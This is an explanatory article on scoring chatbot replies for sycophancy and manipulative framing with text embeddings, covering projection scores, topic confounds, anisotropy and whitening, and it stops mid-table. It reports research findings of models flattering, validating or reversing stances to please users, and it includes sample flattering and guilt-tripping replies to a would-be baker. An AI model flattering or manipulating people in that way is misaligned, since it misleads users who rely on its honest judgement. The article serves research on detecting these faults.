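# Detecting sycophantic and manipulative framing in AI responses with text embeddings

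## What is being detected, and what a text embedding is

Chatbots built on large language models sometimes tell people what they want to hear, and sometimes push them towards a decision by means that have little to do with reasons. Researchers look for these faults by asking human raters, prompting a second language model to grade the answers, or examining the internal computations of the model that wrote them. They can also convert the finished answer into a list of numbers, called a text embedding, and measure where it lies among the embeddings of other texts.

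Suppose a mother of two tells a chatbot that she plans to put her savings into a bakery and expects to break even in the second month, then asks for its opinion. The chatbot could answer neutrally: "Two months is short for a new bakery. Wages and fitting-out costs usually exceed sales at first, so work out how long your savings would last without a profit before you sign a lease." It could flatter her: "What a brilliant plan! You clearly have a head for business, and it makes perfect sense that you want something of your own. Breaking even in month two is well within your reach." Or it could try to make her feel guilty: "Your children are relying on that money. If you spend it on a bakery, you will have to live with what you did to them."

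Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts or a fair judgement support. In ordinary use, the word also implies a motive. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace the word to the Greek for "fig" and "to show" and point out that its historical sense, calculated insincerity for personal gain, presupposes a human with something to gain. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, leave out motive and treat sycophancy as a pattern in what models write, because researchers can seldom observe intent. This approach suits embeddings, which are computed only from the text.

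The guilt-laden answer has a different fault, which is how it tries to lead the reader to its conclusion. Its advice, to be careful with the money, is much the same as the neutral answer's. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that a person can weigh, with manipulation, which circumvents or degrades the person's capacity to reason. The paper distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts someone's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options appear. It defines deception as manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs.

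Manipulation can be open, as when someone tells a mother that she will have wronged her children, though many definitions add that it is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, describes it as often covert. The philosophical paper *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) notes that one standard account treats manipulation as trickery and another treats it as pressure short of coercion, and that each fits only some of the clear cases. This difference matters for detecting manipulation from wording, because pressure usually has to be put into words, while trickery may work by leaving words out. Manipulative framing, then, is wording that influences a reader by pressure, guilt, flattery or selective emphasis instead of by reasons.

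Names for the tactics vary. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation by chatbots, defines "Emotional Blackmail" to include hints that ignoring the AI's guidance will harm family members, and the bakery answer fits that rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* applies "emotional blackmail" to threats to sulk or withdraw friendship, and lists the guilt trip as a separate tactic. Two teams using different definitions could label the same responses differently and end up with different training data. Selective emphasis is even harder to identify. *CLAIM* (2025), a study of courtroom dialogue rather than AI responses, defines "framing the narrative" as highlighting certain aspects of a story to influence how an audience understands it. A reply that told the would-be baker only about bakeries that failed would fit this definition, even if every sentence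 in it were true and calmly worded.

### Agreement, praise and validation

The flattering answer endorses a doubtful forecast, praises the user's business sense and affirms her wish for something of her own. These behaviours can occur separately, and a detector needs different information to catch each one.

Agreement with a false claim has the clearest definition. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses *c* for the user's claim, *y* for the model's answer and *y\** for the truth. Agreement is genuine when *y* = *c* = *y\**, and sycophantic when *y* = *c* but *c* ≠ *y\**. If the user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model answers 5, that is sycophantic agreement, provided the model could have answered correctly. To ensure this, the study kept only questions that the model answered correctly and consistently under a neutral prompt. The definition does not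 depend on tone. "I agree, the answer is 5" and "I agree, the answer is 6" differ by a single digit, and a detector given only the response needs another source for the correct answer.

Some agreement does leave traces in the prose, however. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model reverses its initial stance merely to match the user's stated preference. Establishing a reversal requires two answers, but they asked whether a detector could recognise it from one. They collected 290,460 labelled responses from 17 models across 12 domains of everyday advice, with reversal rates between 5% and 56% depending on the model. Detectors could recognise reversals from the response text alone, though they had to learn subtle patterns from training data. This is encouraging for text-based methods in general, but it does not establish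 how much of the pattern an embedding preserves.

Exaggerated praise looks like an easier target, because praise consists of words on the page. Whether the praise is exaggerated is another matter. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, give the example of congratulating someone on solving 5 + 5, which is fine for a child and absurd for a professor of mathematics. Their measure subtracts the praise that the situation warrants from the praise that the response contains, and counts only the excess:

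$$X = \max(0,\; P - W)$$

Here *P* is the observed praise, added up sentence by sentence according to its intensity. *W* is the warranted praise, which rises with the gap between the quality of the user's contribution and the quality expected from that user. They compute *X* separately for praise of the person, the process and the outcome, then combine the three values with weights.

They tested the measure against human judgements of excessive praise, using AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen excessive response above a randomly chosen acceptable one (0.5 is guessing). Observed praise alone scored 0.851, and the full measure, which adds the user's contribution and expected ability, scored 0.919. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore came from the amount of praise in the text, and the rest came from facts about the user that the response may never mention. Both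 scores were lower against the judgements of two experienced schoolteachers with no training in the method, at 0.758 for praise alone and 0.843 for the full measure. Excessive praise also varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of its answers on moral reasoning and 0.3% of those on chemistry, so a detector could do fairly well on such a collection just by recognising moral questions.

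Validation is the hardest to identify, because often no fact settles whether it is deserved. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in company. A response can preserve face by affirming that self-image or by avoiding anything that would challenge it. One user had pretended to be broke to a girlfriend of two years and asked whether this was wrong. GPT-4o absolved the user and said the pretence came from a sincere wish to understand the relationship. The user had stated no false belief, so a check for agreement with false claims would have found nothing.

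*ELEPHANT* covers four forms of sycophancy: validating the user's emotions or perspective, giving vague suggestions where clear guidance is due, accepting a questionable premise, and siding with the user in a moral conflict whichever side the user is on. General advice has no correct answer to check against, so Cheng and colleagues compared replies from 11 models, including GPT-5, with human replies to the same questions. The models validated the user in 72% of cases, compared with 22% for humans, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60% for humans. For moral conflicts, the researchers presented each dispute from both sides, and in 48% of pairs the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. Either verdict might look reasonable by itself, so the inconsistency appears only when the two are compared.

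Ye and colleagues combine these strands in one scheme, based on a review of 70 papers. They classify sycophancy by whether it concerns the user's position (claims, opinions, values) or the user as a person (abilities, character, feelings), and by whether the model expresses it explicitly, as in open agreement or praise, or implicitly, through framing, omission or tone. The table gives the number of papers for each combination, and a paper can count more than once.

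| What the sycophancy concerns | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that one can verify | 44 | 11 |
| Opinions, preferences and values | 30 | 16 |
| Abilities and character | 12 | 1 |
| Feelings | 11 | 5 |

Research on sycophancy has focused on open agreement with checkable errors. Few studies examine subtler forms directed at the person, such as lowering one's standards for a user or leaving out criticism that might hurt. One might hope that embeddings would help with tone and framing, but this is where labelled examples are scarcest.

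It isn't settled whether those forms count as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Explicit person-directed behaviours averaged 1.15 and implicit ones 0.14, close to neutral. Position-directed behaviours scored about the same whether explicit or implicit. Individual experts disagreed a good deal, although the average ranking was stable. A detector that flagged every warm or deferential answer would therefore flag many responses that specialists hesitate to call sycophantic. A single "sycophancy" score is ambiguous unless we know which of these behaviours it is meant to measure.

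### How an embedding model turns text into a vector

In *Social Sycophancy*, an earlier version of the *ELEPHANT* work, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) used embeddings for a more common purpose, sorting texts by topic. They wanted the personal questions from a large pool of advice questions, so they embedded the questions with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, freely available embedding model, grouped the embeddings into clusters, and kept the clusters about topics such as romantic relationships and emotional fatigue. They used GPT-4o, not the embeddings, to judge whether the answers were sycophantic.

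A text embedding is a fixed-length vector that an embedding model computes from a piece of text. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the vector has 384 numbers, whether the text is a sentence or a paragraph. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. Its layers then adjust each token's vector based on the surrounding tokens, so "terribly" gets a different vector in "terribly effective" than in "terribly managed".

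At this stage there is one vector per token, and the model has to reduce them to one for the whole text. This step is called pooling. A common method is to take the average. If the text has *n* tokens with final vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, then

$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

Some models use the vector of one designated token instead of averaging. Averaging matters for detection because a single fawning sentence at the start of a long, otherwise sober answer supplies only a small share of the tokens, so it may have little effect on the average.

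Many embedding models then divide the vector by its own length, $\hat{e} = e / \lVert e \rVert$, so that every text ends up at distance 1 from the origin. This normalisation leaves only the direction in which the vector points. To compare two texts one takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors, the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

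The numerator is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A similarity of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at a right angle, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. When both vectors have length 1, the denominator is 1, so the similarity equals the dot product. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have similarity 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) have similarity −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of entries.

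What the similarity means depends on training. Developers typically start with pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or two sentences with the same meaning. For a text *q* with true partner *d⁺*, mixed in with unrelated texts among the candidates $d_j$, training reduces the loss

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(q, d^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(q, d_j)/\tau)}$$

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss penalises near misses. The loss falls as *q* moves closer to its partner and further from the rest. Now consider the bakery question as *q*. The neutral answer would make a good partner for it, and so would the flattering one. Both are about bakeries, savings and breaking even, and the unrelated candidates are about something else entirely. Training of this kind mostly rewards similarity of meaning or topic and gives the model little reason to push a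 flattering answer away from a neutral one. Nor does it require the model to discard tone. Some information about tone may well remain in the vector, but nobody put it there on purpose, and one should expect subject matter to dominate.

### The finished text and the model that wrote it

Text embeddings are easy to confuse with a language model's activations, because researchers describe both in terms of vectors, directions and cosines. Activations are the vectors that each layer of a language model computes for each token as the model reads a prompt and writes a reply. An embedding comes from a separate model that reads the reply afterwards, and it depends only on the text supplied. A flattering sentence would have the same embedding whether GPT-5, a much smaller model or a person wrote it.

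*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* reports that genuine and sycophantic agreement can look identical in a model's output but differ in its activations. When the texts are identical, no embedding of the response alone can separate them. In practice, relying on the text alone may reduce performance only modestly. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares activation probes, which are simple classifiers applied to activations, with a classifier that uses only weighted word counts from the response. The word-count classifier's AUROC was 0.01 to 0.03 lower for a Gemma model and 0.03 to 0.08 lower for a Llama model. Word counts are not embeddings, but this suggests that much of the evidence was in the text, at least on those datasets.

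The advantages of embeddings are largely practical. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, which the companies behind closed models do not give to outsiders. An embedding needs only the text of the response, so an outsider can score a commercial chatbot or saved conversations with a model that has since been withdrawn. Embeddings are also inexpensive. Human raters do good work, but *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) observes that their work is hard to scale. An LLM judge also needs only text, but each new question about a response requires another run of a large model. An embedding model is usually far smaller, and once it has computed a vector, comparing that vector with more reference texts takes almost no further computation.

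Finally, an embedding can give a graded score, whereas the judges in *ELEPHANT* return a yes or a no for each form of sycophancy. The score is the embedding's position along a direction, say from neutral to flattering, so a slightly more fawning answer could score slightly higher well before anybody would call it sycophantic. Whether the score rises because of the fawning or because the topic has changed depends on how one constructs the direction.

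## How a direction is built and a response scored against it

Researchers worked out the method on single words before they applied it to whole texts. An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, wanted to compare what the same word means in different communities: calling a toy animal soft is kinder than calling an athlete soft. They used word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that usually appear around it. To build a direction, they chose two sets of "pole words" with opposite meanings, such as *good* and *lovely* against *bad* and *horrible*. They averaged the vectors in each set and subtracted one average from the other:

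$$V^{+} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{+}, \qquad V^{-} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j^{-}, \qquad V_{\text{axis}} = V^{+} - V^{-}$$

The score of a word *w* is the cosine between its vector and this axis:

$$\text{score}(w) = \cos(v_w, V_{\text{axis}})$$

The higher the score, the closer the word lies to the positive pole.

An and colleagues built 732 axes from pairs of antonyms but validated the method on good–bad, where established human ratings exist. With ten hand-picked words at each pole, the method separated positive from negative English words with an AUROC of 0.922, higher than three more complicated methods. When they reduced each pole to a single word and tried all 100 pairings, the average fell to 0.782. *Good* and *bad* scored highest, at 0.924, while *happy* and *evil* scored only 0.672. Adding the ten nearest words to each pole raised the average to 0.806. Poles made from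 the most extreme words in two established sentiment lists scored lower, at 0.778 and 0.675.

The choice of words for the two poles matters a great deal. Someone who puts *flattering* at one pole and *frank* at the other can't tell from the words alone whether the pair will behave like *good* and *bad* or like *happy* and *evil*, and needs labelled examples to find out.

Kwak, An and colleagues (2020), in *FrameAxis*, extended the method from words to texts. They wanted to study framing, in the sense of selective emphasis, and they used 1,621 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as *legal* and *illegal*. For each pair *f*, they first compute the cosine $c_f(w)$ between every word *w* and the axis. The "bias" of a text is the average of these cosines over all its words, with repeated words counted each time. For a text made up of the words $w_1, \dots, w_N$, it is

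$$\text{bias}_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_f(w_i)$$

They also compute an "intensity", the average squared distance of these cosines from $b_f$, the bias of the whole collection of texts:

$$\text{intensity}_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(c_f(w_i) - b_f\bigr)^2$$

Intensity measures strong judgements even when they cancel out in the bias. If a chatbot called the bakery plan brilliant and its budget disastrous, the bias on good–bad would be close to zero, but the intensity would be high. A reply about the local council's opening hours would have low values on both.

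A bias of 0.03 can't be interpreted on its own, so Kwak and colleagues compare it with a null model. They draw 1,000 random samples of the same size as the target text from the whole collection, compute the bias of each, and keep only the axes on which the target differs significantly from the samples (p < 0.05). To test the method, they asked crowd workers which better characterised a group of restaurant reviews, the method's top ten antonym pairs or ten random pairs. The workers chose the method's pairs 87.5% of the time for bias and 75.0% for intensity. This is decent evidence that the axes measure roughly what their labels describe, although ten random pairs are a weak baseline.

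A score meant to measure tone or style can also follow subject matter, an error called a topic confound. In the restaurant reviews, the word *food* has a cosine of 0.43 with *savory* and only 0.16 with *unsavory*, so a review that mentions food often will shift towards "savory" whatever the diner thought of the meal. Kwak and colleagues deal with this by blanking out topic words. Their immigration headlines show a related problem, because the scores followed the words *illegal* and *legal*. The headline furthest towards "illegal" reported that the US would stop deporting some people, and the one furthest towards "legal" defended an immigration order of Donald Trump's. Anyone who read the scores as political positions would have assigned each headline the opposite position.

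### Dictionaries and questionnaires

It is possible to do without opposites and measure only how close a text lies to the quality of interest. Garten and colleagues proposed doing this with the word lists that psychologists already use, in *Dictionaries and distributions* (2018). Instead of counting how often the listed words occur, they average the vectors of the words in the list, average the vectors of the words in the text, and take the cosine of the two averages. *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026) writes the formula as follows, for a text *t* and a dictionary *i*:

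$$D_i(t) = \cos\left(\frac{1}{|t|}\sum_{w \in t} v(w),\; \frac{1}{|i|}\sum_{w \in i} v(w)\right)$$

The advantage over counting is that a text can score highly without using any word on the list. If a list of praise words contains *brilliant* and *superb*, *dazzling* will also raise a text's score, because the vectors of the three words lie close together.

A further step replaces the words with sentences. Psychologists define many of their concepts by questionnaires, and a sentence embedding can represent each questionnaire item whole. *Surveying the Dead Minds* (2024), a study of classical Chinese texts, describes this approach under the name contextualized construct representation. *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers* (2026) uses it to measure honour with 25 items, and individualism and collectivism with 11 each. The score of a document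 *D* is its average similarity to the set of items *Q*:

$$\text{Score}(D,Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\text{Score}(D,q)$$

Closeness to a questionnaire item can be misleading, however. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026) notes that similarly worded items are close to the same speech whatever the speaker feels. For example, two items about sleep will both be close to anything a patient says about sleep. According to *What Reaches Expert Review?* (2026), a paper on writing questionnaire items, a sentence may also resemble its target because it repeats words from the definition or merely shares a general evaluative tone. The paper recommends checking whether the sentence is closer to its intended target than to a plausible alternative.

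The Ottoman study does something similar in its "contrast" version. It expands each item into five sentences that agree with it and five that oppose it, then subtracts one average similarity from the other:

$$\text{Score}_{\text{contrast}}(D,C) = \text{Score}(D,Q_C^{+}) - \text{Score}(D,Q_C^{-})$$

Here $Q_C^{+}$ and $Q_C^{-}$ are the sets of agreeing and opposing sentences for concept *C*. Whatever the two sets have in common, such as their subject or questionnaire style, adds about the same amount to both terms and largely cancels in the subtraction.

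None of these studies embedded AI responses, and applying the questionnaire method to them needs some care. A person who feels low may well write something close to the questionnaire item "I felt depressed", but a flattering chatbot writes "What a brilliant plan!" rather than "This answer praises the user more than she deserves". Items for a flattery score should therefore be examples of flattery rather than descriptions of it, and real responses would serve as well as invented ones.

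### Difference in means

With whole responses on both sides, the recipe becomes the difference in means. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, applied it to sentiment in Danish hymns, Andersen's fairy tales, Hemingway's prose and Plath's poems. They embedded 204 sentences that readers had rated clearly positive and 168 that readers had rated clearly negative. If $\bar{p}$ is the average embedding of the first group and $\bar{n}$ that of the second, the direction is

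$$u = \frac{\bar{p} - \bar{n}}{\lVert \bar{p} - \bar{n} \rVert}$$

Dividing by the length makes *u* a unit vector. The scores of new sentences along *u* had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, compared with 0.60 for the best of the sentiment classifiers and 0.49 and 0.50 for two popular dictionary tools.

Sentences differ in many ways besides sentiment, such as subject, length and century. Lyngbaek and colleagues assume that these differences behave like random noise and shrink towards zero in the average, leaving only sentiment. This is reasonable when the other properties are unrelated to the label. If the flattering examples are mostly about essays and the neutral ones mostly about code, averaging more of them will not remove the difference in subject, which is as systematic as the difference in tone.

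Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) write in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* that the two members of a seed pair should ideally differ only in the dimension under study. They were placing presidential speeches and news articles in time, and to keep politics out of the time direction, they also ran the analysis separately for Republican and Democratic presidents. As a control, they build a direction from randomly chosen texts, assigned to "early" and "late" without regard to their dates, and expect it to produce correlations near zero. The same control would be easy to run for flattery. If a direction built from shuffled labels separated flattering replies from others nearly as well as the real one, the real one would be of little use.

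Chatbot replies are longer than a line of Plath, and length makes a difference. Luongo, Marocco and Milano (2026), in *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection*, built directions from questionnaire items, with "I felt happy" and the like at one pole and "I felt depressed" at the other. They then scored 247 sets of answers from 145 people who had described their own mood. Correlations with clinical questionnaires reached 0.87 for depression when people answered in words or short phrases. Paragraphs did worse when the researchers embedded them whole, and improved substantially when they scored the *k* sentences $s_1, \dots, s_k$ separately and averaged the results:

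$$\text{score}_{\text{mean}}(T) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{score}(s_i)$$

They also tried keeping only the most extreme sentence score. This could suit AI responses, because one fawning sentence at the top of a sober reply would determine the result instead of being averaged out. But one stray sentence could also give an otherwise sensible reply an extreme score.

### The projection score

The scores so far measure position along the direction from the origin of the space, a point with no particular meaning. It is more useful to measure from a baseline. Let *m* be the midpoint of the two averages. The projection score of a response with embedding *x* is then

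$$s(x) = u \cdot (x - m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{p} + \bar{n})$$

In *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, Svozil (2026) gives the same expression for a language model's internal states and notes that the baseline determines where the score is zero. The algebra also applies to text embeddings, but there the score describes only the finished text.

Subtracting *m* shifts every score by the same amount, $u \cdot m$, so it doesn't change how responses rank. With *m* subtracted, a positive score means that the response lies closer to the average flattering example than to the average neutral one, and a negative score means the reverse. Other baselines are possible, including a neutral answer to the same question.

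Feuerstein and colleagues rearrange the formula in a way that makes it easier to interpret. When all embeddings have length 1,

$$u \cdot x = \frac{(\text{average cosine of } x \text{ with the } p\text{'s}) - (\text{average cosine of } x \text{ with the } n\text{'s})}{\lVert \bar{p} - \bar{n} \rVert}$$

The numerator is the contrast score from the Ottoman study, so subtracting two similarities gives the same result as projecting onto a difference in means, up to a constant factor.

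A small example shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose that embeddings had only three coordinates, which happened to stand for code, essays and flattery. (Real embeddings have no coordinates with such convenient labels.) There are two neutral answers, one about a user's code and one about a user's essay, and a flattering version of each. The averages are

$$\bar{p} = (0.4,\ 0.4,\ 0.6), \qquad \bar{n} = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0)$$

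Their difference is (−0.1, −0.1, 0.6), which has length 0.616. Dividing by that length gives *u* ≈ (−0.16, −0.16, 0.97), and the midpoint is *m* = (0.45, 0.45, 0.3). Now a new answer about code arrives, with embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8). Subtracting the midpoint leaves (0.15, −0.45, 0.5), so

$$s \approx (-0.16)(0.15) + (-0.16)(-0.45) + (0.97)(0.5) \approx 0.54$$

| Answer | Embedding | Projection score |
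|---|---|---|
| Neutral, code | (1, 0, 0) | −0.31 |
| Neutral, essay | (0, 1, 0) | −0.31 |
| Flattering, code | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.31 |
| Flattering, essay | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.31 |
| New answer, code | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.54 |

The new answer is more flattering than either flattering example and scores higher. The subject makes no difference among the first four examples, because each side has one about code and one about essays.

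Raw cosine, by contrast, would group the two code answers together and the two essay answers together, regardless of flattery. The neutral code answer has a cosine of 0.8 with the flattering code answer and 0 with the neutral essay answer. Measuring a reply's plain distance from a collection of flattering texts is therefore not much use, because the reply would score as "close to flattery" for discussing the same things as the examples.

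### Scores near zero

The projection score measures only a text's position along *u*, so a score near zero doesn't necessarily mean the text is halfway between neutral and flattering. Any point whose displacement from the midpoint is perpendicular to *u* scores exactly zero, however far away it is. Embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 have 384 dimensions, so a text can differ from the midpoint along 383 dimensions perpendicular to *u* without changing its score.

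If the example had a fourth coordinate, for cookery, a recipe with the embedding (0, 0, 0.15, 0.99) would score about zero. Its distance from the midpoint would be 1.19, while none of the four examples is further than 0.77. The recipe is a different kind of text, for which the direction was never intended, so its score doesn't mean that it is moderately flattering, as it would for advice about code or essays. Computing the distance from the midpoint alongside the score would reveal this, with almost no extra computation.

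The direction also has a small flaw, because balancing the examples corrects only for the topics they contain. A completely neutral recipe, (0, 0, 0, 1), scores −0.15, about halfway from the neutral examples to zero, although it contains no flattery. This happens because embeddings have length 1. When the flattery coordinate of an answer rises from 0 to 0.6, the topic coordinate has to fall from 1 to 0.8, so *u* ends up with small negative entries for code and essays. Neutral answers on those two topics therefore get a slight deduction that neutral recipes don't.

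Real neutral texts can also lie off the line between the two poles. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) split the vector from the average negative sentence to the average neutral one into a part along the sentiment direction and a remainder. They found a remainder, which would not exist if neutral sentences lay on the line, and in their literary corpus the sentences formed a curve. Neutral sentences therefore seem to have properties of their own beyond lacking sentiment. The same may be true of neutral advice, which tends to be full of figures, conditions and next steps, but nobody in these studies checked.

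Mixed texts can also get middling scores, since praise in one paragraph can offset bluntness in the next. With word embeddings, words outside the vocabulary can have a similar effect. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) gives these words a vector of zeros but still counts them in the average, which pulls texts with many of them towards the neutral point.

A clearly positive score needs some care too. Svozil works out what happens when a vector contains two features whose directions are not quite at a right angle. If it consists of an amount *a* along *u* and an amount *b* along another unit direction *v*, then reading it along *u* gives

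$$u \cdot (au + bv) = a + b\,(u \cdot v)$$

The second term is cross-talk. Suppose the directions for flattery and ordinary warmth have a cosine of 0.4. In a warm reply with no flattery (*a* = 0, *b* = 0.5), the warmth would add 0.2 to the flattery score. That is about a third of the distance between the neutral and the flattering answers in the worked example.

In their second study, Lyngbaek and colleagues found that sentiment directions work well on kinds of text they were not built from. A direction built from the literary corpus had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of Facebook posts, compared with 0.68 for a direction built from the posts themselves. Results for less obvious qualities were mixed. For arousal, the intensity of an emotion, the correlation was 0.65 on Facebook posts but only 0.36 on a mixed collection of letters, blogs, fiction and other genres. For dominance, the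 degree of control that a text conveys, it was 0.35 on the mixed collection. Human raters agreed poorly with one another about both qualities in that collection, which may partly explain the low correlations. Raters may also disagree about flattery and guilt, and if they do, a direction for either is unlikely to match the results for sentiment.

### When cosine itself is unreliable

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that the angle between two embeddings, which the arithmetic so far relies on, need not be meaningful for one class of linear models. These models, used in recommender systems, learn a vector for each user and each item so that the dot product predicts what the user will choose. Suppose that two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has (1, 1). The predictions are 2 and 0, and the cosine between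 the films is 0. Doubling the first coordinate of every film and halving the first coordinate of every user changes the films to (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the user to (0.5, 1). The predictions are still 2 and 0, but the cosine between the films is now 0.6.

Whether training rules out this kind of rescaling depends on what it penalises. Let *X* be the table of users' past choices, with the rows of *XA* as user vectors and the rows of *B* as item vectors. One common training objective is

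$$\min_{A,B}\; \lVert X - XAB^{\top} \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert AB^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

The first term measures prediction errors and the second penalises large values. Both depend only on the product $AB^{\top}$. Replacing *A* with *AD* and *B* with $BD^{-1}$, where *D* is a diagonal matrix that rescales each coordinate, leaves this product unchanged because *D* and its inverse cancel. Every such *D* therefore gives an equally good solution, but the cosines can differ. When the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one choice of *D* makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. A second common objective penalises *XA* and *B* separately. This removes the freedom to rescale and makes the cosines unique, although Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are then the best measure of similarity.

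The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but they do not show this. Their first suggested remedy is to train the model directly on cosine similarity, as the contrastive loss described earlier does. Stretching a coordinate would change the cosines and therefore the loss, so training does not leave the scaling arbitrary. For someone scoring chatbot replies, the proof is a stronger reason for caution when the vectors come from a model trained for a different objective.

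Anisotropy is a more practical problem. Embeddings crowd into a few directions, so even unrelated texts look similar. If every vector in the worked example had an extra coordinate with the value 3, the cosine between the neutral code answer and the neutral essay answer would rise from 0 to 0.90, and the cosine between the two code answers would rise from 0.8 to 0.98. The cosines would still differ, but only within a narrow band near the top of the scale, and a cosine of 0.9 would no longer indicate that two texts have anything in common.

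Centring corrects a constant offset of this kind by subtracting the average embedding of a large reference collection from every vector before computing cosines. Projection scores do not need centring because the extra 3 appears in both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and again in *x* − *m*. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026), a study of models that embed images as well as text, gives this cancellation as a reason for building directions from differences.

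It also warns that scores from different embedding models are not comparable. In the example, if the model with the extra coordinate also scaled its vectors back to length 1, every difference would shrink by a factor of about 3.2, and the new answer would score 0.17 instead of 0.54 despite being just as flattering.

### A test of cosine on nineteen embedding models

Centring removes an offset that all texts share, but it doesn't remove large variation along a direction unrelated to meaning. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested how much harm such directions do by comparing 19 embedding models and 19 similarity measures on seven datasets of short sentence pairs, labelled for similarity of meaning, paraphrase or logical inference. The study classed a model as crowded if a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance.

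| | Ten well-spread models | Nine crowded models |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of cosine with the labels | 0.602 | 0.324 |
| Average gain from the best alternative measure | 0.001 | 0.055 |
| Effect on cosine of removing the ten dominant directions | falls by 0.014 | rises to 0.417 |

No simple measure beat cosine on the models with well-spread embeddings, but several did on the models with crowded ones. The most successful compared the rank order of the coordinates instead of their values, so a coordinate far larger than the rest counted only as the largest. The extreme case was GPT-2, an early language model that Parupudi used only to embed finished sentences. One coordinate held 41% of the variance in its embeddings, and the average cosine between two random sentences was 0.996.

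The share of variance in the largest coordinate predicted the gain from switching measures, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the 19 models. The linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2. To test whether crowding was the cause, Parupudi removed the ten dominant directions, which cut the advantage of the alternatives on crowded models by 87%. Removing ten random directions cut it by 10%. Parupudi does not claim this is clean causal proof, because removing a direction also removes anything else that lies along it. On the well-spread models, cosine got worse without the dominant directions, so they evidently held useful information.

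Nine of the ten models trained for comparison by cosine were well spread, including all-MiniLM-L6. E5-Mistral was the exception, so it is worth measuring the spread instead of assuming it. But the labels in these datasets concern meaning, and the texts are short and mostly English. A model could pass this test easily and still place a flattering answer very close to a neutral one. A model that ignored tone might even do fairly well, because two sentences with the same content should count as similar.

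Dominant directions can also distort a difference in means. If texts vary widely along some irrelevant direction, two small groups of examples will probably differ along it by chance, and that accidental difference becomes part of *u*. Whitening is meant to prevent this. It centres the embeddings and then rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction:

$$\tilde{x} = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

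Here *μ* is the average embedding of the reference collection and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. A difference in means computed after whitening gives most weight to directions in which the two groups differ by a lot relative to the variation within the reference collection.

Whitening requires estimating Σ from data. For 384 coordinates, Σ contains 73,920 separate values, so a few hundred responses are not enough, though the texts don't need labels. Whitening also magnifies directions in which texts hardly vary, some of which contain only noise. It can't correct a poor choice of examples, either. If all the flattering responses were about essays and all the neutral ones about code, the whitened direction would still run from code to essays.

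## Keeping topic out of the direction

The worked example gave sensible scores because each side had one answer about code and one about an essay. Suppose instead that the only examples to hand are a flattering answer about an essay, (0, 0.8, 0.6), and a neutral answer about code, (1, 0, 0). Their difference is (−1, 0.8, 0.6), which has length 1.41, so the direction is *u* ≈ (−0.71, 0.57, 0.42). The midpoint is (0.5, 0.4, 0.3). The same projection formula now gives very different scores:

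| Answer | Direction from balanced examples | Direction from flattering essay minus neutral code |
|---|---|---|
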